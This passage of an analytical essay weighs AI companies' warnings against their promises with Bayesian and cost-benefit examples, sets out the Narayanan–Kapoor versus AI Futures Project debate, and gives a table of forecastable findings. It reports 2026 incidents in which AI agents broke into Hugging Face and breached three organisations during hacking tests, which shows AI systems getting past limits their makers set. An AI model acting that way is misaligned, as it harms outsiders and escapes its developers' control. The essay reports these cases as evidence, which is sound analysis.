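Readers who discount AI companies' promises may wonder whether to discount their warnings too. Companies gain customers and investors when people believe their promises. Warnings can scare customers and invite regulation, but they also advertise how powerful the product is, and new rules may burden smaller rivals most. Campaigners who warn about AI can win attention and grants, and companies that want fewer rules benefit when people dismiss those warnings.

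In one passage of his newsletter, Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called AI one of the best ways for humanity to advance, wrote that only hubris or insanity could lead someone to think it free of risk, and said it might soon be able to develop its own successor. Both the benefits and the risks he describes depend on AI becoming far more capable. Anyone who doubts that forecast because Anthropic gains from it has reason to expect less benefit and less harm.

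Actions that cost a company money are better evidence of danger than its warnings. Suppose a company would issue a warning 90% of the time if a danger were real and 60% if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a warning raises a 5% chance of danger only to about 7%. Now suppose the company would delay a valuable product 40% of the time if the danger were real and 5% if it were not. The ratio is 8, so a delay raises the same 5% chance to about 30%. These percentages are invented, but they show why Anthropic's statement that it had delayed training a model over security concerns deserves more weight than a speech about risk.

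Warnings can also matter at lower probabilities than promises. Few people would invest in a product with a 1% chance of working unless the payoff was enormous, but many insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and halves the chance of a disaster that would cost $10 billion. If the chance is 1%, the precaution saves $50 million on average and is worth buying. If the chance is 0.01%, it saves only $500,000, which is less than it costs.

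Narayanan and Kapoor object to using such calculations for AI catastrophe. They argue that there is no useful class of similar events and no precise model, so estimates are personal judgements that can differ by orders of magnitude. In the example above, a difference of that size reverses the answer. The AI Futures Project replies that uncertainty is no reason to act as if the risk were zero. It compares AI with the debate over COVID-19 in early March 2020, when some people extrapolated from the growth in cases and others assumed that this alarm, like most, would come to nothing. The first group was right, but the project chose the example knowing how it ended. It also mentions the 1910 scare over Halley's comet as a warning that proved false.

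The objection weakens the case for very expensive precautions, but cheap ones are still justified. In the example, a precaution costing $400,000 is worth buying at either estimate.

Some evidence about the dangers of AI comes from events that have already happened, so it doesn't depend on how often past alarms about technology were false. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

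These incidents are good evidence that current systems can get past limits their makers set and harm outsiders. They are much weaker evidence about catastrophe, because the companies had been testing the systems' ability to hack. They also count against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. Their best reply is that giving an agent a route to the internet is already deployment, and that tighter controls would have prevented the incidents. But in that case AI companies are among the deployers, and they adopt new systems faster than anyone else.

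### Findings that would change the balance

A single model should not change anyone's mind. Narayanan and Kapoor said so in 2025, when disappointment with GPT-5 was winning them new readers, and the point applies equally to GPT-6.2. The findings below would be more informative. The 2028 date comes from Clark's forecast, the 2029 date from a 2025 survey of forecasters, and the 2035 date from the AI Futures Project's range, counted from 2025. The other two dates are judgements.

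| Finding | Date | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| A controlled trial inside an AI company measures how much one more index point adds to research output | End of 2027 | Towards self-sustaining acceleration if the gain is above 15%, towards normal technology if it is below 9% |
| An AI system builds a better successor without human help. Clark gave this a 60% chance | End of 2028 | Towards acceleration, but only if the gains soon spread beyond software and mathematics |
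| Growth in computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, triples its pace. Experts gave this a 20% chance and superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, 8% | 2029 | Towards acceleration |
| AI clearly beats trained teams of people at forecasting elections and wars, which Narayanan and Kapoor predict it will not do | End of 2030 | Against normal technology |
| AI companies still need growing numbers of researchers to keep up the pace | 2035 | Against the AI Futures Project |

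The second finding alone would not settle much, because Narayanan accepts that a lab may achieve some form of self-improvement. He would ask whether the system had only tried thousands of small adjustments or had replaced the creativity of researchers everywhere.

Narayanan and Kapoor give few dates, and the AI Futures Project complains that it cannot get them to commit to a timeline. They answer that detailed scenarios of future years make sense only to people who already expect superintelligence. That is a fair reason not to write one for 2035, but a theory that change will take decades still needs milestones.

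A judge can decide in advance how much each finding will count. Suppose she thinks the two views equally likely, and that a broad acceleration by the end of 2029 has a 60% chance if the AI Futures Project is right and a 10% chance if Narayanan and Kapoor are. Her confidence in the AI Futures Project's view should then rise from 50% to 86% if the acceleration happens and fall to 31% if it doesn't.
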